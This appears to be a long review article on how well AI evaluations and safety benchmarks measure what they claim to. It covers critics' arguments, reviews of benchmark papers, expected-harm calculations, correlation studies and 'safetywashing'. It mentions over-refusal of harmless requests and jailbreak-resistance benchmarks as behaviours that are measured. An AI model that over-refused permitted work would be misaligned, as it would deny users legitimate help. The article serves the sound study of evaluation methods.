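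These limits are serious, and Barnett and Thiergart call them fundamental to the present approach of judging a system by its observed behaviour. Their weakest step is inferring "evaluations cannot" from "nobody has a principled method". They show that testers can't prove a model lacks an ability, but most safety decisions don't require proof. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) think a developer can argue convincingly that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, provided the developer shows a large margin of safety. Their example is GPT-2, which is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although it is difficult to rule out later improvements to such systems. They also expect this argument to stop working as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. On that view, the limits are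 less absolute than Barnett and Thiergart claim, but will become more important.

### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on how someone uses it, and that the model usually has no information about that use. An attacker can leave the harmful part out of the request. Examining a model alone therefore can't establish whether it is safe from misuse.

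Their clearest example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email might say only that a project deadline is near and that the details are attached. A marketing department or a manager could send the same text. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say the same of accurate news summaries, to which a propagandist can later add misleading context. A more rigorous benchmark of refusals would not solve either problem.

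They say the claim applies mainly to misuse, and they make exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They still want independent testers to find out what attackers can now do with the best models, so that others can strengthen defences such as email filters. They also want testers to measure marginal risk, the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and other tools.

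Traditional safety engineering supports the emphasis on context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts AI developers' frameworks with a "downstream" view, on which nobody can assess a system's benefit or risk apart from its application. But Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show only that a model can't reliably tell good uses from bad ones, not that all models are equally dangerous in bad hands. A model that can't write a coherent paragraph is little use to a fraudster, and testers can establish that limitation without knowing who will use the model. The biological example also depends on a factual claim about the models of early 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor said that information about pathogens was already easy to find and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. How much a model helps with those steps can change from one model to the next, and experiments can measure it.

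Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Shah and colleagues agree that judging misuse requires looking at how people will use a system. But they consider misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, a property of the system itself, so examining the model could in principle reveal it.

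The two sceptical arguments conflict over misuse. Barnett and Thiergart think testing works best there, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor chose it as their main example of where testing a model can't settle the matter. They disagree partly because they ask different questions. Barnett and Thiergart ask whether skilled testers can find a way to do serious harm with a model, and sometimes the answer may be no. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone could misuse it at all, and they say the answer is always yes.

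### How much proof is enough

Much of the disagreement with the critics is about what a test must establish before someone may act on it. Suppose delaying a release costs a company $1 million, releasing a dangerous model would cause $50 million of harm, and a delay would prevent that harm. The delay is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. An evaluation that raises the company's estimate from 1% to 5% therefore justifies a delay, even though the model is still probably harmless. An evaluation that lowers the estimate from 5% to 3% does not justify a release, because 3% is still above the threshold.

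An alarm can therefore need much less proof than a reassurance. This explains how the AI Security Institute can call the science too immature for certification and still advise governments on its results. But the test still has to be valid. If dangerous and harmless models set off the alarm equally often, the company's estimate should stay at 1%. The company can know to raise it to 5% only if someone has checked how the test relates to real danger, which the critics say evaluators neglected to do.

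People who agree on the evidence might still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and want regulation that could halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They would set conservative limits and stop when a model crosses one. They worry that a company will respond to an alarming result by saying the science of evaluations is too young to justify stopping. Critics of evaluations could unintentionally give it that excuse. Shah and colleagues also favour precaution against severe harm, but they write that giving up the benefits of advanced AI would require "significant evidence". A developer that followed their view might continue after an ambiguous result that Barnett and Thiergart would treat as a reason to stop.

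The other main disagreement is whether evaluators can repair the faults. Some repairs are straightforward, such as METR's correction of its curve. Others may cost more than anyone will pay. METR's author estimates that finding the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, while METR's whole suite had about 230 in March 2026. A commenter in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, an online discussion, expects tasks to become exponentially harder to build and time as they get longer. The commenter also expects the tests to become less valid, because most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained.

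Apollo Research and the other critics who want a mature science are counting on these costs staying manageable. Barnett and Thiergart think the present kind of testing can't supply the missing assurance, however thorough it becomes, and they recommend research into other ways of showing that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think better evaluation would require studying more than the model. To judge the danger from AI-written phishing, for example, an evaluator would also have to find out how many of the emails get past existing filters.

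## What systematic reviews of benchmarks found

The review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues partly confirmed the critics' predictions. Nearly half of the papers gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But most papers did define what they were trying to measure, and very few claimed more than their definition allowed. A 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks found that most of them measure how often a model fails but not how much harm each failure could do.

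### How Bean and colleagues read the papers

The keyword search had left 2,189 papers, too many to read closely, so Bean and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, sort them by title and abstract. This removed 1,251 papers that did not create a benchmark, 92 that relied on audio, video or other formats, and 324 whose main contribution was something else. Twenty-nine experts divided up the remaining 522 and kept 445.

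The team checked the automatic step by sorting 50 of the papers by hand. The model had kept eight of the nine relevant papers and two irrelevant ones. If it missed one in nine relevant papers throughout, the review is missing about 55, though nine papers are too few for a reliable estimate.

One reviewer took the lead on each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. For a random sample of 46 papers, two reviewers answered the questions independently, which gives some idea of how much the answers depend on the reviewer. The table shows some of the main results alongside kappa, a measure of how often the two reviewers agreed. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more often than if they had picked answers at random, and 1 when they always agree. For a yes/no question, it is twice the share of papers on which they agree, minus one.

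| What the paper does | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% | 54% | 0.073 |
| Measures something whose definition is contested (among papers with a definition) | 47.8% | 49% | 0.317 |
| Gives evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% | 0.305 |
| Compares its results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% | 0.220 |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% | 80% | 0.610 |
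| Keeps its claims within its definition | 96% | 93% | 0.854 |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not given | not given |

The average kappa for agreement between reviewers was 0.524 across the 30 questions the team checked, which the reviewers call moderate. Reviewers nearly always agreed on simple facts, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available, but often disagreed on the questions that matter most for validity.

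The result for definitions is the least reliable. The reviewers agreed on 54% of the papers in the check, but two people answering at random, each saying "yes" 78% of the time, would agree on about 66%. With so few papers in the check, chance could explain the difference, but the true share of papers with a definition might be well above or below 78.2%.

### What the percentages mean

Public summaries overstated how often benchmarks lack clear definitions. The Oxford Internet Institute said in its press release that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. In an opinion piece, *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues wrote that about half of the papers gave no clear definition. In the review itself, only 21.8% gave none. The "half" seems to come from the separate question of whether people agree on what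 the term means. A paper can define a contested term clearly, for example by listing exactly which replies it counts as harmless. On their laboratory's website, Bean and colleagues say more carefully that roughly half lack "clear, uncontested definitions".

The figure of 53.4% for papers that presented evidence of validity is generous. It includes papers that used real programming problems, which is a reason to trust a coding benchmark, but also papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers compared their results with anything outside the benchmark. The 35.2% that compared them with similar benchmarks had at least some evidence that could have counted against their benchmark's validity.

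Few papers compared benchmarks with real use. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, such as helping doctors in practice rather than answering medical exam questions. But the counts in their appendix show that this figure includes 119 cases in which the reviewers judged the benchmark already realistic, so no comparison was needed. Only 23 papers, about 5%, made a comparison. The reviewers may have judged too many benchmarks realistic, since on another question they found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

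The appendix also has a result that favours benchmark designers. The reviewers judged that 435 papers kept their claims within the scope of their own definitions and 18 did not, and they agreed with each other on this question more than on almost any other. This is evidence against the charge that researchers routinely overstate their results, at least in peer-reviewed papers. It doesn't fully answer Raji and colleagues, because a paper that defines "reasoning" very broadly can make equally broad claims and still pass. In 196 cases the reviewers thought the benchmark was presented as measuring everything its definition covered, which is much closer to what Raji and colleagues criticised.

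Many designers also chose their questions by convenience. In 12.3% of papers, they used only datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they used such datasets for part of the benchmark. Designers drew at least some items at random from a defined set of possible tasks in 17.1% of papers and reused material from older benchmarks in 42.6%. A convenient set of questions can still be good, but its designer has less reason to expect a model's score to hold for other questions of the same kind.

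Exact match, a simple method better suited to measuring arithmetic than harmlessness, was at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of papers and the only method in 40.7%. Only 17.1% had a language model judge the answers, and 13.0% used human ratings.

Bean and colleagues also say that nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area. This is less damning than it sounds, because if every paper had a 70% chance of following each of five good practices, independently of the others, 83% would fall short on at least one. The separate percentages are more informative. The low figure for statistics is the most worrying, because without an estimate of uncertainty readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

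### Safety benchmarks mostly count failures

The 2026 review of safety benchmarks covers topics including bias, privacy, resistance to attack and physical danger. It drew on preprints and on papers from machine-learning, language and fairness conferences. The reviewers read the papers in batches until new batches stopped revealing new kinds of practice, at around 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to be sure. Two authors first practised on ten benchmarks and compared their answers. One author then classified each benchmark and another checked the result.

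Stopping at that point is a good way to learn what kinds of practice exist, but it doesn't guarantee that the percentages are right, because a practice may be more or less common in the rest of the field than in the first 160 papers. The safety reviewers treat their exact counts as indications of a trend.

They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only predefined, known risks, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). They also found that 89% use test data fixed in advance, and 68% judge replies to single messages in isolation. Judging replies this way misses harm that builds up over a conversation, such as when someone gradually reveals a suicidal plan.

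For 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only score is the share of replies that pass or fail, and only 36 of the 210 grade how severe a failure is. A model that writes two mild insults in response to 100 requests would therefore get the same 98% pass rate as a model that gives two sets of working instructions for a poison.

The review also suggests that benchmark designers know about uncertainty but seldom measure it. Of the 210 benchmarks, 198 acknowledge it, typically in a disclaimer. Designers who try to reduce it mostly check whether human or automated judges agree. Some designers give confidence intervals, and a few test different wordings or repeat the whole run.

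Only 79 of the 210 safety benchmarks explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Definitions therefore look weaker here than in the review by Bean and colleagues, but the two results don't conflict, because a designer can define harm clearly without relying on an outside source.

### From a refusal rate to expected harm

The safety reviewers propose a simple way to make refusal rates say more about real use. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are:

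expected failures = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model from April 2024.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Expected failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 84.4% | 0.05% | 8 |
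| Hate or toxicity | 86.0% | 0.14% | 20 |
| Violence or extremism | 68.2% | 0.79% | 251 |
| Sexual content | 65.3% | 5.93% | 2,058 |

GPT-4 Turbo refused requests for violent and sexual content at nearly the same rate, but the formula predicts about eight times as many failures for sexual content because people request it more often. A developer who saw only the refusal rates would have no reason to expect this difference.

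The method can change the ranking of models when categories are added together, although the reviewers say it leaves the ranking unchanged. They are right within a single category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ranked second of 20 models by overall refusal rate, which also covers categories outside the table, and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B ranked seventh. But across the table's four categories, Llama would fail about 1,370 times per 100,000 requests and Opus about 2,000 times. Sexual content makes up most of that total, and Llama refused 80.2% of the sexual requests while Opus refused 68.8%.

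The total does not show that Llama was safer, because it gives an explicit story the same weight as encouragement to self-harm, and Opus was much better at refusing requests about self-harm. Accounting for prevalence therefore makes it more important to grade severity. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones and that WildChat's users resemble other users, though the reviewers acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample. If a model refused every self-harm request in the test, the formula estimates that it will have zero failures, but a finite test cannot establish that a model never fails.

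A second example adds severity in the form of money. The reviewers estimate what a medium-sized platform might pay each year because users trick a model into reproducing copyrighted material. They multiply five numbers:

- the model's failure rate on such requests (0.6%)
- the share of requests that try to trick it (about 1%)
- the share of infringements that lead to legal action (about 0.2%)
- the number of requests a year (3.6 million)
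- the average damages ($31,591)

The product is about $13,600, which the reviewers round to $10,000 and offer as an illustration rather than a prediction. It shows that a failure rate below 1% can still cost money, but the figure is very uncertain. The 1% covers all attempts to trick the model, not just those concerning copyright, so it is probably too high. If all five numbers were three times too high, the product would be 243 times too high.

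Their most developed example estimates the harm from chatbots' replies to American teenagers who ask about mental health. It combines the quality of each model's replies with estimates of how many teenagers use the model, how often each problem arises and how serious that problem is. For conversations about suicide attempts that led to injury, the estimated harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both models' replies fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The difference comes from the assumption that OpenAI's product reaches 59% of these users and Anthropic's reaches 3%. Per conversation, the estimated harm was about a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol.

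A regulator could use the 14-fold figure to decide which product to examine first, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two products. The figure also depends on an automated judge that exactly matched an expert's rating on 77% of 30 sampled items.

These methods suit harms that are common enough to count, but they are much harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. Few people ask a chatbot to help them make a pathogen, most of those who do are probably curious or testing it, and one serious attempt could matter more than thousands of ordinary failures.

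### Reviews that counted other things

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices covering each stage of a benchmark's life. Quality varied widely. Most of the benchmarks neither reported whether differences between results were statistically significant nor made the results easy to replicate. The sample is too small to give precise shares for the whole field, and following good practice doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is valid. But the study did find significant problems in commonly used benchmarks, which influence more decisions than obscure ones do.

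*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews criticism of benchmarks, drawing on about 100 studies from several academic fields. It is meant for policymakers and auditors as well as developers. The problems it covers include weak construct validity and incentives to game tests. The review shows which faults researchers have found, but it can't show how common those faults are, because a sound benchmark that nobody had reason to criticise would be unlikely to appear in it.

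*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a broader survey, covers 373 studies of evaluation and safety. It does not combine their results into an overall estimate because the studies measured different things in different ways. One study it describes examined saturation, which occurs when the best models score so close together that a benchmark barely distinguishes them. Of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. The share was 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those less than two years old, so replacing old tests with new ones solved the problem only briefly, if at all. Saturation weakens any claim based on a small difference between two leading models, though it doesn't make a benchmark invalid.

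These reviews are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Ulurmak and Kurban cite both Bean and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre's review, so the doubts all three raise about construct validity are partly repetition. The finding about statistics is better supported, because Bean and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues both examined benchmarks directly, with different selections and different lists of questions, and both found that most designers omit the statistical step.

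### Whether validation fell behind

Whether tests outpaced the science of measurement depends on how the share of new tests with evidence of validity changed over time. Bean and colleagues recorded how many papers discussed validity in each year, but their written results give only the overall share, 53.4%. They released their data, so other researchers can calculate the yearly shares.

Even then, the answer would be unreliable, because two reviewers gave the same answer to the validity question for only 54% of the papers. If their mistakes were random and spread evenly over the three possible answers, that level of agreement would mean each reviewer was wrong about 30% of the time. A real rise of 20 percentage points would then show up as a rise of only 11, so a modest improvement could look like a flat line in the data.

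The number of papers rose every year, so the 53.4% with evidence of validity mainly reflects recent benchmarks. The other 46.6%, about 207 papers, had no such evidence. The keyword search had found almost nothing from 2018 and 2019, so the number of unvalidated benchmarks must have grown a great deal, even if their share fell.

Fewer papers met the stricter standard, which requires data from outside the benchmark. Only 23 compared their results with a more realistic setting. That share may have risen from almost nothing, but it can't have risen far. Some designers may have published a comparison later, in a separate paper that the reviewers would not have counted.

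Bean and colleagues suggest that the science could also have fallen behind because evaluation moved in the past decade from well-defined tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, to vague ones, such as reasoning and harmlessness. They wrote that the problems had become much harder and "the methods need to catch up". Evaluators can check a digit recogniser by comparing its answers with the right digits, but they have no such answer key for harmlessness. On this account, validation could lag even if designers put as much effort into it as before, because each new benchmark needs more.

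The reviews support the claim that many unvalidated tests have accumulated, but they do not show that designers became less careful as the number of tests grew.

### Tests by companies and government institutes

Policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depend on dangerous-capability evaluations, but the reviews cover few of these. Company researchers wrote many of the papers that Bean and colleagues examined. The reviewers classed 33 as the work of industry alone, 186 as joint work with academics, and 230 as the work of academia alone. But companies chose which of their papers to submit to a conference, and the review did not cover tests that a company runs before a release and describes briefly when the model comes out. The safety review covered a wider range of work because it included preprints, but it was also limited to tests written up as papers.

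Some of the findings probably carry over to tests for dangerous capabilities. "Autonomy" and "ability to help make a weapon" are at least as hard to define as "reasoning". When a company uses a public multiple-choice benchmark as a first check for dangerous knowledge, it inherits any faults in that benchmark. Tests are rarely compared with real use even in subjects such as medicine and programming, so such comparisons are unlikely to be common where real use would be a crime.

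The finding about statistics applies less directly to company tests of dangerous capabilities. Conference papers mostly rank models, so chance can easily change their conclusions. A company that wants to know whether a model can carry out a certain cyber attack may need only one clear success. If the model fails, though, the company needs to know how many attempts the model made and how likely the test was to miss a rare success.

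At least two well-known sets of dangerous-capability evaluations do better than the typical conference benchmark. METR times skilled people on many of its tasks and publishes margins of error, two practices that most conference papers lack. Bean and colleagues cite the Google DeepMind evaluations by Phuong and colleagues as a good example. Phuong's team defined its targets clearly and repeated its trials. It found that a model's highest-scoring answers were ones it was unlikely to produce, so the model could do the tasks but would usually fail them, which an average score would have hidden.

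Two good examples don't show what is typical, particularly as both organisations published their methods in detail. Private tests could be better than conference benchmarks, because the testers have more money, access to experts and a specific decision to make, or worse, because nobody outside needs to approve them and a company may prefer a result that lets it release its model. Bean and colleagues' published codebook would be a reasonable starting point for finding out. Researchers could apply it to companies' safety reports on new models and to government institutes' reports, after dropping the questions that apply only to rankings and adding some about how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. Companies would have to disclose more for this to work, because a reviewer can't judge a test's definition or sampling when a report gives only its name and a score.

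## Whether scores track the property a benchmark names

The review by Bean and colleagues judged benchmarks by what their designers wrote about them. But a designer can define a property such as bias carefully and still write a test that measures something else. A more direct check is to run many models on many benchmarks and see whether tests named for the same property rank the models alike.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. It found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently. It also found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models so similarly that the scores give no reason to think the two kinds measure different things.

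### Separating the property from the method

One check on whether scores track the property a test names comes from psychology. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing the results in a table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Two tests meant to measure different things may give similar results because they share a format. For example, some people do well on multiple-choice exams in any subject.

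Suppose an evaluator measures bias and reasoning, each with a multiple-choice test and a free-response test, and runs all four tests on the same 50 models. A correlation of 1 means two tests rank the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Set A | Set B |
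|---|---|---|---|
| Bias multiple-choice, bias free-response | Property | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning multiple-choice, reasoning free-response | Property | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Bias multiple-choice, reasoning multiple-choice | Format | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Bias free-response, reasoning free-response | Format | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Bias multiple-choice, reasoning free-response | Neither | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Bias free-response, reasoning multiple-choice | Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |

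In set A, tests of the same property agree even when their formats differ, and tests of different properties agree only weakly. In set B, the multiple-choice bias test agrees much more closely with the multiple-choice reasoning test than with the other bias test, so its scores probably reflect how models handle multiple-choice questions more than they reflect bias. An evaluator who ran only the two multiple-choice tests might wrongly conclude that better reasoning makes models less biased.

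Real benchmarks don't form such a neat grid, because nobody has built a test of every property in every format. Few, if any, have been validated well enough to serve as a standard for the others. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks.

### From 56 benchmarks to 48

The researchers began with HELM and the catalogue of safety datasets by Röttger and colleagues, then added others. Seventeen of the 56 benchmarks test capabilities such as reasoning, and 39 test aspects of safety such as refusal, bias and privacy. Designers describe their targets in different words, so the researchers had to group the benchmarks under common labels. For example, they put one benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and another of "content safety" under the label "safety detection". This grouping may account for some of the disagreement between benchmarks with the same label.

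They then removed four benchmarks on which the best model barely outscored the median one, and four on which formatting problems had distorted the ranking. One of the latter four, bAbI, had 52 questions whose answer was a two-step route such as "west north". The prompt included an instruction to reply with a single word, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

### Which labels the scores support

Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.29 higher for pairs of benchmarks with the same capability label than for pairs with the same safety label. For refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations were near zero or negative. A developer could therefore make a model look more or less biased than a rival just by choosing a different bias benchmark.

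Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Apart from summarisation, two with different labels agreed as well, on average, as two with the same label. If one model beats another on a reasoning benchmark, it is about as likely to win on a knowledge benchmark as on a second reasoning benchmark. The gap between capability and safety labels also appeared when the researchers split the models by release date, at 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for the rest.

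Rankings use only total scores, so Desai and colleagues also examined individual answers on 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong questions. They wanted to know whether a single ability could explain a model's answers on two benchmarks, or whether it needed a separate ability for each. The test has five steps:

1. Take two benchmarks, cut the larger one at random to the size of the smaller, and record which questions each model got right.
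2. Hide 20% of those results.
3. From the rest, estimate a difficulty for each question and one ability for each model. The chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), which is 50% when the two are equal.
4. Estimate again, but give each model a separate ability on each benchmark.
5. Predict the hidden results both ways and compare the accuracy.

The AUC measures accuracy as the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. ΔAUC is the AUC with separate abilities minus the AUC with a shared ability.

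Suppose one model has an ability of 1 on the first benchmark and −1 on the second, and another model has the reverse. On a first-benchmark question of difficulty 0, their chances of answering correctly are 73% and 27%. A single ability would average out at 0 for each model and predict 50% for both. Separate abilities would distinguish the models, so ΔAUC would be positive.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average ΔAUC |
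|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

These differences are small. A ΔAUC of 0.032 means that, with separate abilities, a right answer ranks above a wrong one in about three more cases out of 100. The differences still agree with the rankings, because separate abilities help slightly less for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. The published margins of error are very narrow, but they reflect only the choice of questions, so a different set of models could change the figures by more than those margins.

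### Over-refusal as the well-behaved exception

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Designers built benchmarks for it because a model can get a perfect score on an ordinary refusal benchmark by refusing everything. They expected strict models to do well on refusal and badly on over-refusal, and the two scores were in fact negatively correlated, at −0.42 on average when higher is better on both. One of the over-refusal benchmarks, OR-Bench, also fitted its own label much better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

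The high ΔAUC in the table is weaker evidence that refusal and over-refusal are separate properties, because a single trait, strictness, might explain both sets of answers. The shared-ability calculation assumes that a better model does better on both benchmarks, so it cannot describe a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason, but do not report doing so for over-refusal.

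### Format against property

Some bias benchmarks give separate scores for race and gender. If gender bias were a single property, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, the correlations within a benchmark were higher by an average of 0.72. This closely resembles set B in the invented table.

The researchers also examined what predicted the correlation between any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free response with exact match, and free response with a language model as judge. Sharing a format was about twice as strong a predictor as sharing a label (a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks scored by a judge model and all others, sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.526 and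 sharing a label no longer helped predict the correlation.

The second result is less striking than it looks because format and label overlapped almost completely. A judge model scored nine of the ten sets of refusal results and none of the reasoning or comprehension results. The main exception is a multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which grouped with other multiple-choice tests, as the format explanation predicts. Separating the effects of format and label would require putting the same refusal questions in several formats or using judge models to score reasoning. The race and gender comparison is better evidence that design matters because it holds the type of property fixed.

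### A bias benchmark that may measure reasoning

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, asks questions about short passages. In one passage, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, but it may also be bad at detecting when information is missing.

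Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). An earlier analysis of HELM scores had also grouped BBQ with reasoning.

One weakness of the test is that bias benchmarks agree poorly with one another, so even a good one might correlate only weakly with the rest. The 0.15 shows that BBQ accuracy doesn't fit its group, but the group may not be a good standard for bias. The researchers applied the same test to DecodingTrust-Fair, which asks models to predict people's incomes and penalises different predictions for different groups. Its scores followed knowledge more than bias, by 0.14. A model that knows more about real income gaps may predict larger ones and get a worse fairness score.

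The result for BBQ matters because developers rely on the benchmark. Desai and colleagues checked 11 model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Three included BBQ accuracy, and two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, included no other bias benchmark. A higher score could mean that those models had become less biased, or only that they had become better at reading comprehension.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

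Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had raised a similar concern two years earlier in *Safetywashing*, which found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were strongly correlated with general capability. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score that captured about 71% of the variation in results across 26 chat models, then correlated it with each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher safety score is always better, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score worse on safety.

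| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Matching human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, passage gives the answer | Bias | 0.77 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −0.31 |
| BBQ, passage leaves the answer open | Bias | −0.37 |
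| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. By that standard, the top four look like capability tests, although a correlation with a combined score tends to be higher than one with a single test. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present a gain in capability as progress on safety. A developer could do this by training a larger model and advertising its better TruthfulQA score.

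The scoring rule alone can make a calibration score track accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that is right on 90% of questions and always assigns 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right on 60% and always assigns 60%. Yet their Brier scores, which average the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The scores differ because the Brier score combines calibration with accuracy. Across chat models, better Brier scores went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.955, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.201.

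A high correlation with capability doesn't prove a test is invalid. Knowledge of ethics may really increase with a model's capability, and ETHICS may measure that knowledge well. The objection is to treating the improvement as a result of safety work. Knowledge of ethics also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Ren and colleagues found that scores on benchmarks of ethical behaviour, such as those for sycophancy, did not improve with capability as ETHICS scores did.

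The 2026 data support this finding for some properties but not for safety as a whole. For pairs of one ethics and one capability benchmark, ΔAUC was 0.012, the same as for pairs of capability benchmarks. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, but by only 0.04 on average. Refusal benchmarks largely reflected something other than capability. The two studies share several benchmarks, so the second partly repeats the first with newer models.

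The two halves of BBQ also complicate the claim that it measures reasoning. In the 2024 data, scores correlated with capability only on the half whose passages give the answer. Desai and colleagues averaged the two halves, so their result does not show which half is responsible. Developers could help by reporting the two scores separately.

A WMDP score can mix hazardous knowledge with willingness to answer. The benchmark is meant to test the knowledge, using multiple-choice questions, but Desai and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions. Its low accuracy on those questions doesn't show whether it knew the answers, which matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

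### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with two authors from the UK AI Security Institute, used answers from 192 models to estimate each model's ability on each of eight safety benchmarks. It then used the 134 models with complete data to look for a few underlying factors that could explain the pattern, without first grouping the benchmarks under labels. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

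| Benchmark | Intended property | Factor | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Judge model |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Judge model |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Refusal strictness | Judge model |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Avoiding over-refusal | Refusal strictness, reversed | Judge model |
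| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Truthfulness | Trained classifier |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases |
| Health-ORSC | Handling harm in context | Contextual harm | Matching set phrases |

Desai and colleagues asked whether benchmarks with the same label agree, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked which benchmarks agree, whatever their labels. This difference explains why their results seem to conflict. Desai and colleagues found disagreement, but the later analysis found groups of benchmarks that agree, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which had a correlation of 0.89. It also supports the complaint about labels, since the five benchmarks of refusing harmful requests ended up in three different factors. Both studies found that refusal and over-refusal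 scores move in opposite directions, and the factor analysis treats them as two ends of one trait.

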